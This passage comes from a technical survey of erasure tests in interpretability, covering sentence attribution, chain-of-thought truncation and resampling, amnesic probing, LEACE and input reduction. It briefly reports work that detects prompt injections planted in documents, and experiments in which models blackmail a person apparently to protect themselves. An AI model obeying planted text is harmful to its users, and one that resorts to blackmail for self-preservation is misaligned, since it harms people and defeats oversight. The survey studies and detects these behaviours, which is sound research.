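A fall of 2.3 in this score means the answer has become ten times less likely. The score takes one run per erasure, but it depends on wording as well as content. If an erasure leads the model to write "nineteen" instead of "19", the score falls even though the answer is the same. Sampling answers and counting them avoids this problem but takes many more runs. With 100 samples before the erasure and 100 after, two rates near 50% have to differ by about 14 percentage points for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance.

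The erased units are also larger, usually sentences or passages of a document, or steps of written reasoning. Long texts often repeat information, so erasing one copy may not change the model's output even if the model relies on that information.

### Finding the sentences behind an answer

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, trace an answer to sentences in the documents that the model received with the question. Their method has three steps:

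1. Delete a random half or so of the sentences, and record the probability of the original answer. Repeat this for 32 to 256 random deletions.
2. Convert each probability to log-odds, and fit a linear model that predicts them from which sentences remain. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights, so most sentences get a weight of zero. A sentence's weight is its score.
3. Check the scores by deleting the one, three or five top-ranked sentences together and measuring how far the answer's log-probability falls.

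In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a 98-sentence text about Antarctica, because only two sentences had much effect on the answer. The number of deletions needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested two models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on news summaries and on questions about Wikipedia articles and sets of short documents. Even with only 32 deletions, their method matched or beat rankings based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. Attention did nearly as well as their method on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Deleting each sentence in turn finds, by definition, the sentence whose deletion has the largest effect, but it takes about 166 runs for the average Wikipedia article in the test.

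The method can also find a prompt injection, which is text planted in a document to take over the model's response. On Phi-3-mini, it ranked the planted text first in 90% of handwritten attacks and 85% of computer-optimised attacks, though there were only about 20 of each. On Llama-3-8B, it did so in 90 of 91 cases. The paper's summary figure of over 95% therefore doesn't hold for Phi-3-mini. In one failure, the planted text only added a false detail to an otherwise normal answer. Scoring just the sentence with that detail, instead of the whole answer, might have identified the planted text.

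The influence of repeated information is harder to measure. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the log-odds of the answer are 4 if either remains and −4 if both are gone. If each random deletion removes each sentence with probability one half, both are gone a quarter of the time, and a linear fit to many deletions gives each sentence a weight of 4, half of their joint effect of 8. With five copies, each weight drops to 0.5, and 32 random deletions have a 36% chance of never removing all five at once.

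Cohen-Wang and colleagues recognise this weakness and suggest checking the linear model on fresh random deletions. This check works well for two copies, but fresh deletions would rarely remove all five. Searching the text for the copies and deleting them together is safer.

A low score can also mean that the model had already learned the answer in training. When Llama-3-8B named the party of the Australian politician Robert Askin, the top sentence in the article scored only 0.04, compared with 34 for the top sentence behind one news summary. Training may explain the low score, or the article may name the party too often for random deletions to remove every mention. Deleting the whole article would help separate these explanations, because if the answer's probability stayed high, the model did not need the article.

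### Redacting the words that a model names

A tester can also ask a language model which words it needs and then erase them. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) did this in two ways in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* In the first, the model lists the words it could not answer without, and a program replaces them with "[REDACTED]". In the second, the model redacts the words itself. The same model then receives the redacted text in a new chat, where "unknown" is a permitted answer. Its choice of words passes as an explanation if it can no longer answer.

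They tested five models released in 2023, using only texts that the model had first classified correctly:

| Task | Listed words | Redacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | Mistral 7B did far better than the rest | Falcon 40B did best |
| Questions about short stories | Llama 2 70B was unreliable | Falcon 40B did best |
| Simple questions about where someone is | Llama 2 70B did well | Llama 2 70B did well; Falcon 40B did worse than Falcon 7B |
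| Whether one text follows from another | Llama 2 70B did well | Llama 2 70B did well |

Changing the prompt made little difference for Llama 2 70B. Madsen and colleagues conclude that users should not generally trust such explanations, which is reasonable given how much the results vary. The location questions are also unusually easy to explain, because only a person and a place matter.

A model can fail the test even if the named words mattered, because other words with the same message may be enough to keep the answer. It can also pass for the wrong reason, since it might answer "unknown" whenever a text is heavily redacted. Madsen and colleagues found that mentioning redaction in the prompt barely affected accuracy on intact text, but this does not measure the effect of the redactions themselves, which could be tested by redacting the same number of random words.

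*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same check to newer explanations of both kinds. The 2023 rankings are weak evidence about current models, but anyone can repeat the test because it needs only ordinary chat access.

### Cutting written reasoning short

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the answer depends on this text. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, asked for an answer immediately, and counted how often it matched the answer the model gave after the full reasoning. In a second test, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

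Their score is the area above the curve that plots matching answers against the share of reasoning kept. A score of 0 means that the answer never changed, and a higher score means more dependence on the reasoning. These are some of the results for a model with 175 billion parameters:

| Task | Cutting short | Adding a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
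| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a model can depend on its reasoning without benefiting from it. Lanham and colleagues also found that replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not raise accuracy, and that rewording it did not lower accuracy much. The benefit of reasoning therefore seems to come from its content rather than from extra computing time or information hidden in the wording.

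On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model, probably because the larger model needed the reasoning less on these questions. On addition problems, models depended more on the reasoning as the problems got harder, so the result does not mean that large models ignore their reasoning on tasks that are difficult for them.

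*LIFT* (2025) turns truncation into a score for each step. For a question q, an answer a and reasoning steps r₁ to rₙ, the score of step i is

log p(a | q, r₁ … rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

Truncating the reasoning just before step i measures the effect of losing that step and everything after it, which shows whether the opening steps are enough. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) also deletes one step at a time and keeps the rest. This shows whether the deleted step is necessary, which is a different question, though the paper calls deletion a stricter test.

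Another problem with truncation is that the last sentences of the reasoning usually state the answer, so cutting them removes text the model could simply copy. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that models mostly copy such statements when they process finished reasoning, even if the earlier steps were needed to produce it. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) reports evidence against copying as a general explanation. Deleting every sentence that declared the answer changed accuracy little or not at all, whereas cutting progressively longer endings steadily lowered it. The effect may differ between models and tasks, but a tester can check for it by deleting answer statements before truncating.

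Some models reach a high probability for their answer almost immediately. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model asked to find the fastest of five runners. The answer's probability was already 0.97 at the first step, and the next ten steps, all correct calculations, changed it by at most 0.03. In another trace, from Qwen2.5-14B, the probability jumped from 0 to 1 between the second and third steps. These examples were selected, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

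### Letting the model continue without a step

Forcing an immediate answer can miss steps that matter because of what they lead to. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead remove a sentence and let the model write the rest of its reasoning again, 100 times. They compare the resulting answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the sentence:

importance = KL(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it)

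KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is 0 when they are identical. For example, if the model is right 80% of the time with the sentence and 30% without it, and always gives the same wrong answer when it errs, the sentence's importance is 0.58. The calculation leaves out continuations whose first new sentence is too similar in meaning to the one removed.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its initial reasoning pointed to 20, because it counted four digits for each 6, but the leading zero doesn't count, so the right answer is 19. In the 13th sentence, it decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. Continuations that included this sentence were far more likely to end at 19. Forcing the model to answer right after this sentence did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model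 had not yet done the conversion.

This difference appeared across 20 reasoning traces for 10 maths problems, all from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Calculations ranked as most important when measured by forced answers, while sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or returned to an earlier step ranked highest when measured by resampling. The sample is small, partly because resampling requires a lot of computation. A trace of average length has 144 sentences and would need about 14,400 continuations.

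A model may also write the removed idea again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until the idea no longer reappeared, and measured the answers only in those continuations. They tested four models in a scenario where models sometimes blackmail a person, apparently to protect themselves. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed how often the models blackmailed someone (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

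Part of that difference comes from the selection rule, because a continuation in which no blackmail plan ever appears will rarely end in blackmail, whatever causes such plans. Self-preservation could still be a motive despite its low scores, since the model could react to a threat in the prompt without writing about it. Erasing the threat from the prompt would test that possibility more directly.

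Macar and colleagues also found that inserting handwritten sentences, or sentences from other traces, had little effect on the final decision, while sentences that the model produced at that point had larger effects. An edit that does not fit the surrounding reasoning may therefore make the model seem less dependent on its reasoning than it is.

Another of their experiments shows that erasing part of a prompt but keeping the reasoning that followed can understate that part's effect. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 reasoning traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then deleted the hint, kept the first part of the reasoning and let the model continue. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had already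 influenced the reasoning they kept, so to measure its full effect, a tester has to delete it and generate the reasoning from the beginning.

Resampling requires access to the model's full reasoning and a way to restart the model partway through it, which is easiest with public weights. The models in the blackmail experiment, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1-0528, are from 2025 or earlier, so these results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

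### When the answer stays the same

An unchanged answer shows that the model did not need the erased text, given what remained and how the tester asked for the answer. It doesn't show that the model ignored the text when it was present. Several explanations are possible, and each suggests a further test:

| Possible explanation | Further test |
|---|---|
| The question alone is enough | Erase all the reasoning |
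| The model memorised the question in training | Erase all the reasoning, and compare with new questions of similar difficulty |
| Another step contains the same information | Erase both steps |
| The remaining text states the answer | Delete every statement of the answer |
| The model writes the missing step again | Resample until the idea stays away |

Models may have memorised the answers to public test questions. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) compares questions that models had seen in training with new ones, and the gap in accuracy widens sharply as more of the reasoning is removed. A tester who used only questions the model had seen could wrongly conclude that it rarely needs its reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) avoids many such cases by leaving out questions that the model answers correctly without reasoning, but its results apply only to questions where reasoning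 helps.

A model may also use written reasoning on a question it could answer without it. Adding mistakes to the reasoning can reveal this. On all eight tasks in the 2023 experiments, adding mistakes changed the answer more than truncation did. On OpenBookQA, for example, the scores were 0.15 for mistakes and 0.07 for truncation. The gap suggests that the model sometimes followed reasoning it did not need, although the tests also differ in that the model continues its reasoning after a mistake but not after a cut.

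## Erasing units and directions inside the network

Deleting text from a prompt shows whether a network relies on it, but not how the network represents that information. A tester who has the network's weights can erase values inside the network. The network runs up to some layer, the tester overwrites part of that layer's output, and the remaining layers compute a prediction from the altered values.

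### Single dimensions and hidden units

Li and colleagues tested small networks trained on eight word-level tasks, such as tagging parts of speech, recognising names and predicting how often a word occurs. Each network took a word as an embedding of 50 numbers and passed it through two hidden layers of 50 units each. They set one number at a time to zero and scored it by the relative change in log-probability, as they did for words.

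With GloVe embeddings, a published set of word vectors, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When it was removed and new networks were trained, dimension 26 became dominant. Importance spread across most of the other dimensions only after both were removed.

| Removed before training | Part-of-speech accuracy | Named-entity accuracy | Error in predicting word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.2% | 95.4% | 0.349 |
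| Dimension 31 | 91.5% | 95.4% | 0.355 |
| Dimensions 31 and 26 | 91.4% | 95.9% | 0.413 |

The original networks relied on dimension 31, but the tagging tasks did not require it.

Both dimensions track how common a word is, with an R² of 0.55 for dimension 31 and 0.27 for dimension 26. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks used word frequency because it was helpful, but could get enough information from other dimensions. They report that performance does not drop without the two dimensions. This is true for tagging, but the error in predicting word frequency rose by 18%, as expected if the two dimensions encode it.

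Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen values during training, spread importance more evenly but lowered part-of-speech accuracy with GloVe from 91.2% to 85.7%. Importance was also more even in higher layers, and Li and colleagues conclude that the final decision is more robust to a change in any one unit there. Losing many units at once could still change the decision, since the units may be redundant, like A and B in the toy network.

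### Channels that are enough to keep the class

In a convolutional network, each layer outputs a stack of grids called channels, and each channel records where one learned pattern appears in the picture. Fong and colleagues applied their fixed-area method to channels by giving each one a single mask value. The program looks for the mask m that maximises

g(m · h(x)) − λ · Rₐ(m)

where h(x) is the layer's output, g stands for the remaining layers up to the class score, and Rₐ is the sorted-area penalty, with a now counting channels. The mask needs no smoothing, since neighbouring channels have no special relation to each other.

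They tested a GoogLeNet layer with 528 channels, each a 14 by 14 grid. For every image, they tried 21 mask sizes, from 1 channel to all 528, and reported the smallest that restored the class score to its original value. In one example, 25 channels (less than 5% of the layer) were enough, though they tried no size between 20 and 25.

Because a list of channel numbers is hard to interpret, Fong and colleagues generated one picture to match the layer's original activations and another to match only the selected channels. Comparing the two shows which features of the photograph the selected channels represent.

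To find channels tied to a class, they averaged the masks of all ImageNet validation images in that class and picked the channel with the highest average. The two channels they show look specific to their classes, but the method doesn't check whether a channel that often helps one class helps others just as often. A tester could check this by erasing the channel and measuring how far each class's score falls.

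### Predicting what a layer can do without

The earlier example of a network that compares the number of 8s and 1s in a sequence comes from *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* by De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020). They argue that a search that keeps only a single 8 suffers from hindsight bias, because it uses the final answer to decide what the network could have ignored.

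Their method, DiffMask, trains small classifiers to predict which tokens the tester can erase:

1. Run the network and record its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.
2. At every layer up to a chosen depth, a small classifier takes the hidden states and votes to keep (1) or erase (0) each token. The mask is the product of the votes, so one vote to erase is enough.
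3. Replace the embeddings of erased tokens with a learned vector b, run the network again and compare the two outputs.

Training keeps as few tokens as possible, on condition that the outputs differ by no more than a margin chosen by the tester. In practice, it minimises

number of tokens kept + λ · (difference between outputs − margin)

and adjusts λ along the way, raising it when the outputs differ too much.

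The classifiers learn from the whole dataset and receive only the states up to the chosen layer. If those states do not yet show whether 8s or 1s are more common, a classifier cannot single out one 8 that happens to be enough, so it has to keep every digit that might matter.

De Cao and colleagues checked this on a counting network whose workings they could largely deduce. Its first layer processes each digit separately, together with the two digits whose counts are being compared, so it cannot count. It produces states that distinguish those two digits from all others, and the next layer does the counting. If those digits are 8 and 1, a correct explanation should therefore give equal weight to the state of every 8 and every 1. DiffMask's scores matched this almost exactly, with a divergence of 0.00. The divergence was 0.27 for an exact search for the smallest set and 0.18 to 0.27 for three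 other methods. When DiffMask could use only the embeddings, it kept every digit.

This test covers only states that come before the count. States in later layers may already contain the answer, which a classifier could use to choose a small set of tokens, much as a search does. DiffMask's results therefore need more caution for late layers than for early ones.

The method can also erase hidden states instead of input tokens. In a BERT model for film-review sentiment, erasing the input tokens that mark the start and end of the text had no effect, but their hidden states were among the most important. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the network gathers information from the sentence at these positions.

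### Removing a property instead of a unit

A property such as part of speech may be spread over hundreds of units. Researchers often look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the property from hidden states. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore removed the property from BERT's hidden states and measured how well the model could still predict words.

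A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the units, which amounts to measuring the state h along one direction. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the projection

h′ = h − (w · h) w

removes it. For example, if a probe uses the sum of two units, the state (5, 1) becomes (2, −2). The sum is now 0, while the difference between the units is still 4.

After one probe's directions are removed, a new probe can usually find the property in other directions, so Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a probe, removes the directions it uses, and repeats until a new probe does little better than always guessing the most common label.

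Removing hundreds of directions could harm any network, whatever those directions represent, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The results below are for BERT's final layer, which has 768 dimensions. BERT's normal accuracy is so high because its input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, intact | Random directions removed | Property removed |
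|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

A probe can detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information does not harm word prediction. Removing the directions that encode the 12 part-of-speech tags lowers word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by about 4, so the loss comes mostly from what the removed directions represent.

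The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker. Elazar and colleagues count them among the important properties, but removing 738 random directions does almost as much damage as removing grammatical relations. When they replaced the word to be predicted with a MASK token, accuracy was 4.67% after either removal. By their own rule, that result is no evidence that the model uses grammatical relations.

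A second control tests whether the projection removed more than the intended property. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct tag back to the model as extra input and retrained the final prediction step. With the word hidden, accuracy recovered fully for the 12 part-of-speech tags. For grammatical relations it recovered only to 20.5%, compared with 57.0% before the projection, so the projection had evidently removed far more than the grammatical relation.

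The effect also varied widely between types of words, which the averages don't show. With the word hidden, removing the 12 tags lowered the score by 74 points on conjunctions and 66 on determiners such as "the", but only 9 on nouns. The model began to replace function words with content words, for instance predicting "rotate" for "and".

### Erasing a property with fewer directions

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) replace the repeated probing with a formula. A linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average state. If every class has the same average state, no linear classifier can predict the class better than a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss (a family that includes the usual training losses). Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse, so equal averages are both necessary and sufficient for linear erasure.

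Of all the linear edits that achieve this, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the states:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is a state and μ is the average state. W rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions linked to the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For k classes, LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions.

Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags. LEACE removed 17 directions, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left the tags partly predictable. Erasure did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. Elazar and colleagues had also found layer 11 most important when the word was visible, after subtracting the effect of removing random directions. The peak at layer 6 therefore probably reflects how much INLP removed rather than how much BERT uses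 part of speech there.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) likewise favours more targeted methods over INLP. Mean projection, the simpler of its two alternatives, uses the class averages to find the directions to remove. It takes less computation than LEACE but has weaker theoretical backing.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

Making the class averages equal does not remove all information about the class. Suppose a unit is always 0 for nouns and either −1 or 1, equally often, for verbs. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but a later layer could still identify every verb because the unit is nonzero only for verbs. If a prediction stays the same after linear erasure, the network may therefore still rely on the property.

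A property can also survive among inputs with the same task label. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, study this in chest X-rays, where a hospital might want to share image embeddings for detecting a collapsed lung without revealing which patients had a chest tube. The two are strongly associated. Suppose that 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without, and that one number in the embedding has these averages after erasure:

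| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| No collapsed lung | −0.6 | 0 |
| All patients | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Across all patients, the averages with and without a tube are equal, as LEACE requires. But among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube still tend to have lower numbers. He and colleagues prove that, when two yes-or-no labels are associated, no edit can equalise the averages both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal of the diagnosis. They tested four image networks on 85 pairs of facial attributes, and in all four, information about the erased attribute remained within groups after LEACE.

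He and colleagues are concerned with privacy, but their result also limits what erasure tests can show. If performance falls after a tester erases information about the tube, the edit may also have removed part of the signal for a collapsed lung, which the network would need even if it ignored tubes. Their variant of LEACE equalises the averages within each diagnosis and, on the X-rays, recovered most of the performance that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE. The variant is suited to testing whether a network uses the tube beyond what the diagnosis implies, since it leaves the tube partly predictable from the diagnosis.

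### When later layers restore the property

A network may also recompute a property after a tester has erased it. Elazar and colleagues measured this by erasing information about 12 part-of-speech tags at one layer of BERT and training new probes on the layers after it. When the word was visible, these probes lost 6 to 13 points of accuracy after erasure at one of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points after erasure in the second half of the network.

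This recovery can explain why early erasure did little damage to word prediction when the word was visible. Later layers could recover the part of speech, probably from the word's identity, which the projection left largely intact. When the word was hidden, probes after erasure at layer 2 reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, close to the 32% from always guessing the most common tag, and layer 3 and its neighbours were among the most important for word prediction. A small effect from erasing a property at one layer is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it, unless a probe shows that later layers failed to recover it.

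Belrose and colleagues made recovery harder by erasing part-of-speech information before every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. Because erasure at one layer changes the states that follow, they fitted LEACE one layer at a time and passed the erased states on to the next. The table shows the error of four language models in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an older linear method, and the last row is the error from guessing tokens by their frequency alone.

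| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing erased | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Token frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues call this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. The results are convincing that erasing this information harms prediction, but the size of the harm is harder to interpret. After LEACE, Pythia 12B does worse than guessing from token frequency alone, although losing part-of-speech information should not stop a model from favouring common tokens. Erasure at every layer probably also produces states unlike any the model processed in training.

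The random control does not rule this out, because it matches the number of directions but not how much the states vary along them. A few random directions in a large space usually account for little of the variation. Erasing an unrelated property that accounts for a similar amount of variation would be a stricter control.

### Zero, the average or a learned value

Erasing a unit inside the network also requires a replacement value, and zero is not always neutral. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 4 to 6 with an average of 5, and the next layer multiplies it by 2. If the activation for one input is 5.5, setting it to zero lowers the result by 11, while setting it to the average lowers it by 1. The drop of 11 includes the unit's average contribution of 10, so only the remaining 1 reflects how this input differs from the average.

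This matters for the GloVe result because Li and colleagues set dimension 31 to zero. If its values are far from zero for most words, part of the dimension's dominance may come from the abnormal input rather than from the loss of information about word frequency. Retraining without the dimension doesn't distinguish these explanations, but repeating the test with the dimension set to its average value would help.

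Zero is a more natural replacement value for a single GoogLeNet channel, whose units output exactly zero when inactive. But keeping 25 channels means setting the other 503 to zero at once, which a real photograph is unlikely to do.

De Cao and colleagues learn the replacement b instead of using zeros, because using zeros assumes that a zero vector carries no information. Since training chooses b to make as many erasures harmless as possible, b will tend to make tokens look less important than a fixed replacement would. A learned vector can also carry information, for example by shifting the output towards a common answer.

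LEACE moves the erased component to its average, whereas SAL sets it to zero. On LLaMA 7B, erasing part of speech raised the error by 1.04 bits per byte with LEACE and by 2.55 with SAL. SAL also ignores correlations between features, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from using zero. A tester could find out by rerunning SAL with the average restored.

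## Telling reliance from artefacts

A poor replacement can distort any erasure test. When a test searches for the mask that lowers the class score most, it may also select a mask that lowers the score by adding a disruptive pattern rather than by removing what the network relied on. In Fong and Vedaldi's experiments, such patterns appeared as swirls on the rim of a cup and as sharp marks in the sky beside an untouched pole.

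They argue that networks learn from natural images, so unnatural ones can unsurprisingly produce nonsensical outputs. A network in normal use would almost never receive such an image, but a search for the largest effect is very likely to find one. Adding more kinds of replacement to the search doesn't reliably prevent this, since the search that produced the swirls already combined a constant colour, noise and blur.

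### What jitter, smoothness and a coarse mask prevent

A swirl in the mask may lower the score only when its lines fall on particular pixels. Jitter steers the search away from such masks by averaging the score over small shifts. Shifts of 0 to 3 pixels horizontally and vertically give 16 possible alignments, and a mask that lowers the score from 0.9 to 0 at just one of them still has an average score of 0.84. Blurring a dog's face lowers the score at every alignment, so it still works under jitter.

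The smoothness term penalises strong patterns much more than faint ones, because it cubes the differences between neighbouring cells. A checkerboard of fully kept and fully erased cells has 1,512 hard edges on the 28-by-28 grid. At 0.01 each, they add about 15 to a total in which the class score can fall by at most 1. A faint checkerboard that alternates between 1 and 0.9 adds only 0.015. Faint patterns matter because imperceptible noise can make a network misclassify an image (an adversarial example). Enlarging and blurring the coarse mask helps by flattening most of any pattern that alternates from cell to cell.

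These measures only make artefacts less likely, so a finished mask still needs checking. Fong and Vedaldi blurred their learned masks further and then applied a threshold, which left plain shapes with every pixel either kept or erased. They used these shapes to replace parts of 5,000 ImageNet photographs with blur, noise or a constant colour. As they raised the threshold, GoogLeNet's class probability fell quickly with all three replacements, including those they had not used to learn the masks. The shapes had no fine swirls, so the fall did not depend on fine detail in the mask.

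This transfer check, though, doesn't compare the learned masks with random shapes of equal size. That comparison matters because raising the threshold also enlarges the erased area, and erasing enough of any photograph lowers the score. In the earlier ResNet-50 results, learned masks filled with black did no better than random regions.

A strange-looking mask is also a good reason to examine both the search and the image. When Fong and Vedaldi learned masks for adversarial images, the masks looked abnormal, and a classifier trained on 4,000 masks could distinguish them from the masks of clean images 93.6% of the time. They tried only one kind of attack, however.

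### Cutting a question down to one word

Text models show a similar problem even when the tester only removes words. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed the words that seemed to matter least and examined what remained. Their method, input reduction, has three steps:

1. Score each word by how much the probability of the predicted answer falls without it. To save runs, estimate this fall by multiplying the word's embedding by the gradient and adding up the products.
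2. Remove the word with the lowest score.
3. Score the remaining words again and repeat, stopping just before the prediction changes.

An added beam search looks for the shortest possible inputs. At each step, it considers up to five of the least important words for removal and follows several shortened versions in parallel. It uses the network's own prediction, never the correct label.

One example comes from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. The passage says Nikola Tesla used money from John Jacob Astor to fund his Colorado Springs experiments, and the question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Feng and colleagues left the passage intact and reduced the question to "did". The network still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

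Such short remainders were typical, averaging 2.27 words for SQuAD questions, 1.50 for the second sentence of SNLI pairs and 2.30 for questions about photographs (VQA). Feng and colleagues then gave original and reduced inputs to separate groups of people, using 200 examples per task that the network had answered correctly. The last column of the table comes from a remedy they tried afterwards.

| Task | People, full input | People, reduced input | People, reduced input after fine-tuning |
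|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.4% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.5% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% | 63.9% |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% | 51.9% |

The small drop in the "neither" row is probably misleading, because "neither" is a natural answer when the second sentence is a single word. People preferred the reduced SQuAD questions to random cuts of the same length only 54% of the time.

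In another SQuAD example, the question is where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage gives a practice site for each of the two teams. The search removed "Broncos" first. From then on, a reader could not tell which team the question was about, but the network kept giving the right answer with about the same confidence. Feng and colleagues consider this a failure of the network, not of the importance score. That seems right, since the low score correctly showed that the network didn't need the team's name to give this answer.

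They attribute the results mainly to overconfidence. Training rewards a network for giving the correct label a high probability but never teaches it to give low confidence on nonsense inputs. Copies saved earlier in training behaved similarly, so stopping sooner would not have solved the problem.

Their remedy was to fine-tune each network on normal and reduced inputs together, maximising

sum of log f(correct label | normal input) + λ · sum of entropy(output | reduced input)

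The entropy term rewards the network for spreading its probability over many answers on reduced inputs. Fine-tuning lengthened the reduced SQuAD questions from 2.27 to 4.97 words and left accuracy on normal questions about the same (77.4% before, 78.0% after). After fine-tuning, the question about Tesla shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?". Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs had no such effect.

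Longer questions are easier for people to answer, which could explain part of the gain in the table. But people also chose the reduced SQuAD questions over random cuts of the same length 63% of the time, up from 54% before fine-tuning, so length is not the whole explanation. The fine-tuning targeted exactly the inputs that input reduction produces, however, so other kinds of nonsense might still get confident answers.

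### Confident predictions from 5% of the pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect in images but explained it differently. They applied the backward search for sufficient subsets to CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, and kept the 5% of pixels (about 51 of 1,024) that the search removed last. On ImageNet, removing one pixel at a time would have taken about 4 billion runs per image, so they used the gradient to remove 100 at a time and kept 10%.

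A ResNet20 trained on ordinary images classified 92.5% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, whether it was given the full images or only the selected 5% of pixels. It was slightly more confident with the 5%. With a random 5% of pixels, its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the images from the selected 5% of pixels averaged 19.2%. They averaged 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half of them. Human accuracy on full images is about 94%.

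Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, which means finding strong evidence for a class in pixels that have no meaning to people. They argue that the pixels contain real statistical patterns and that overconfidence alone cannot explain the results. To support this, they trained new networks on only the reduced images. Each figure in the table is the accuracy of a network trained and tested on the same kind of image.

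| Network and dataset | Full images | Selected pixels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 (5% kept) | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet (10% kept) | 77.2% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (10% kept) | 76.1% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

Selecting the pixels made a large difference on CIFAR-10 but a much smaller one on ImageNet, where a new network could learn most of the task from any scattered tenth of the pixels. For Inception v3, the correct class was among the top five guesses more often with random pixels (85.4%) than with selected ones (83.7%).

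### When the mask carries the answer

High accuracy on selected pixels is convincing only if the selection itself does not reveal the class, as it can in the following example. Suppose a selector network receives equal numbers of cat and dog photographs and decides which pixels to pass to a second network, the predictor. The two networks train together, with a reward for correct predictions and a penalty of λ for each pixel kept.

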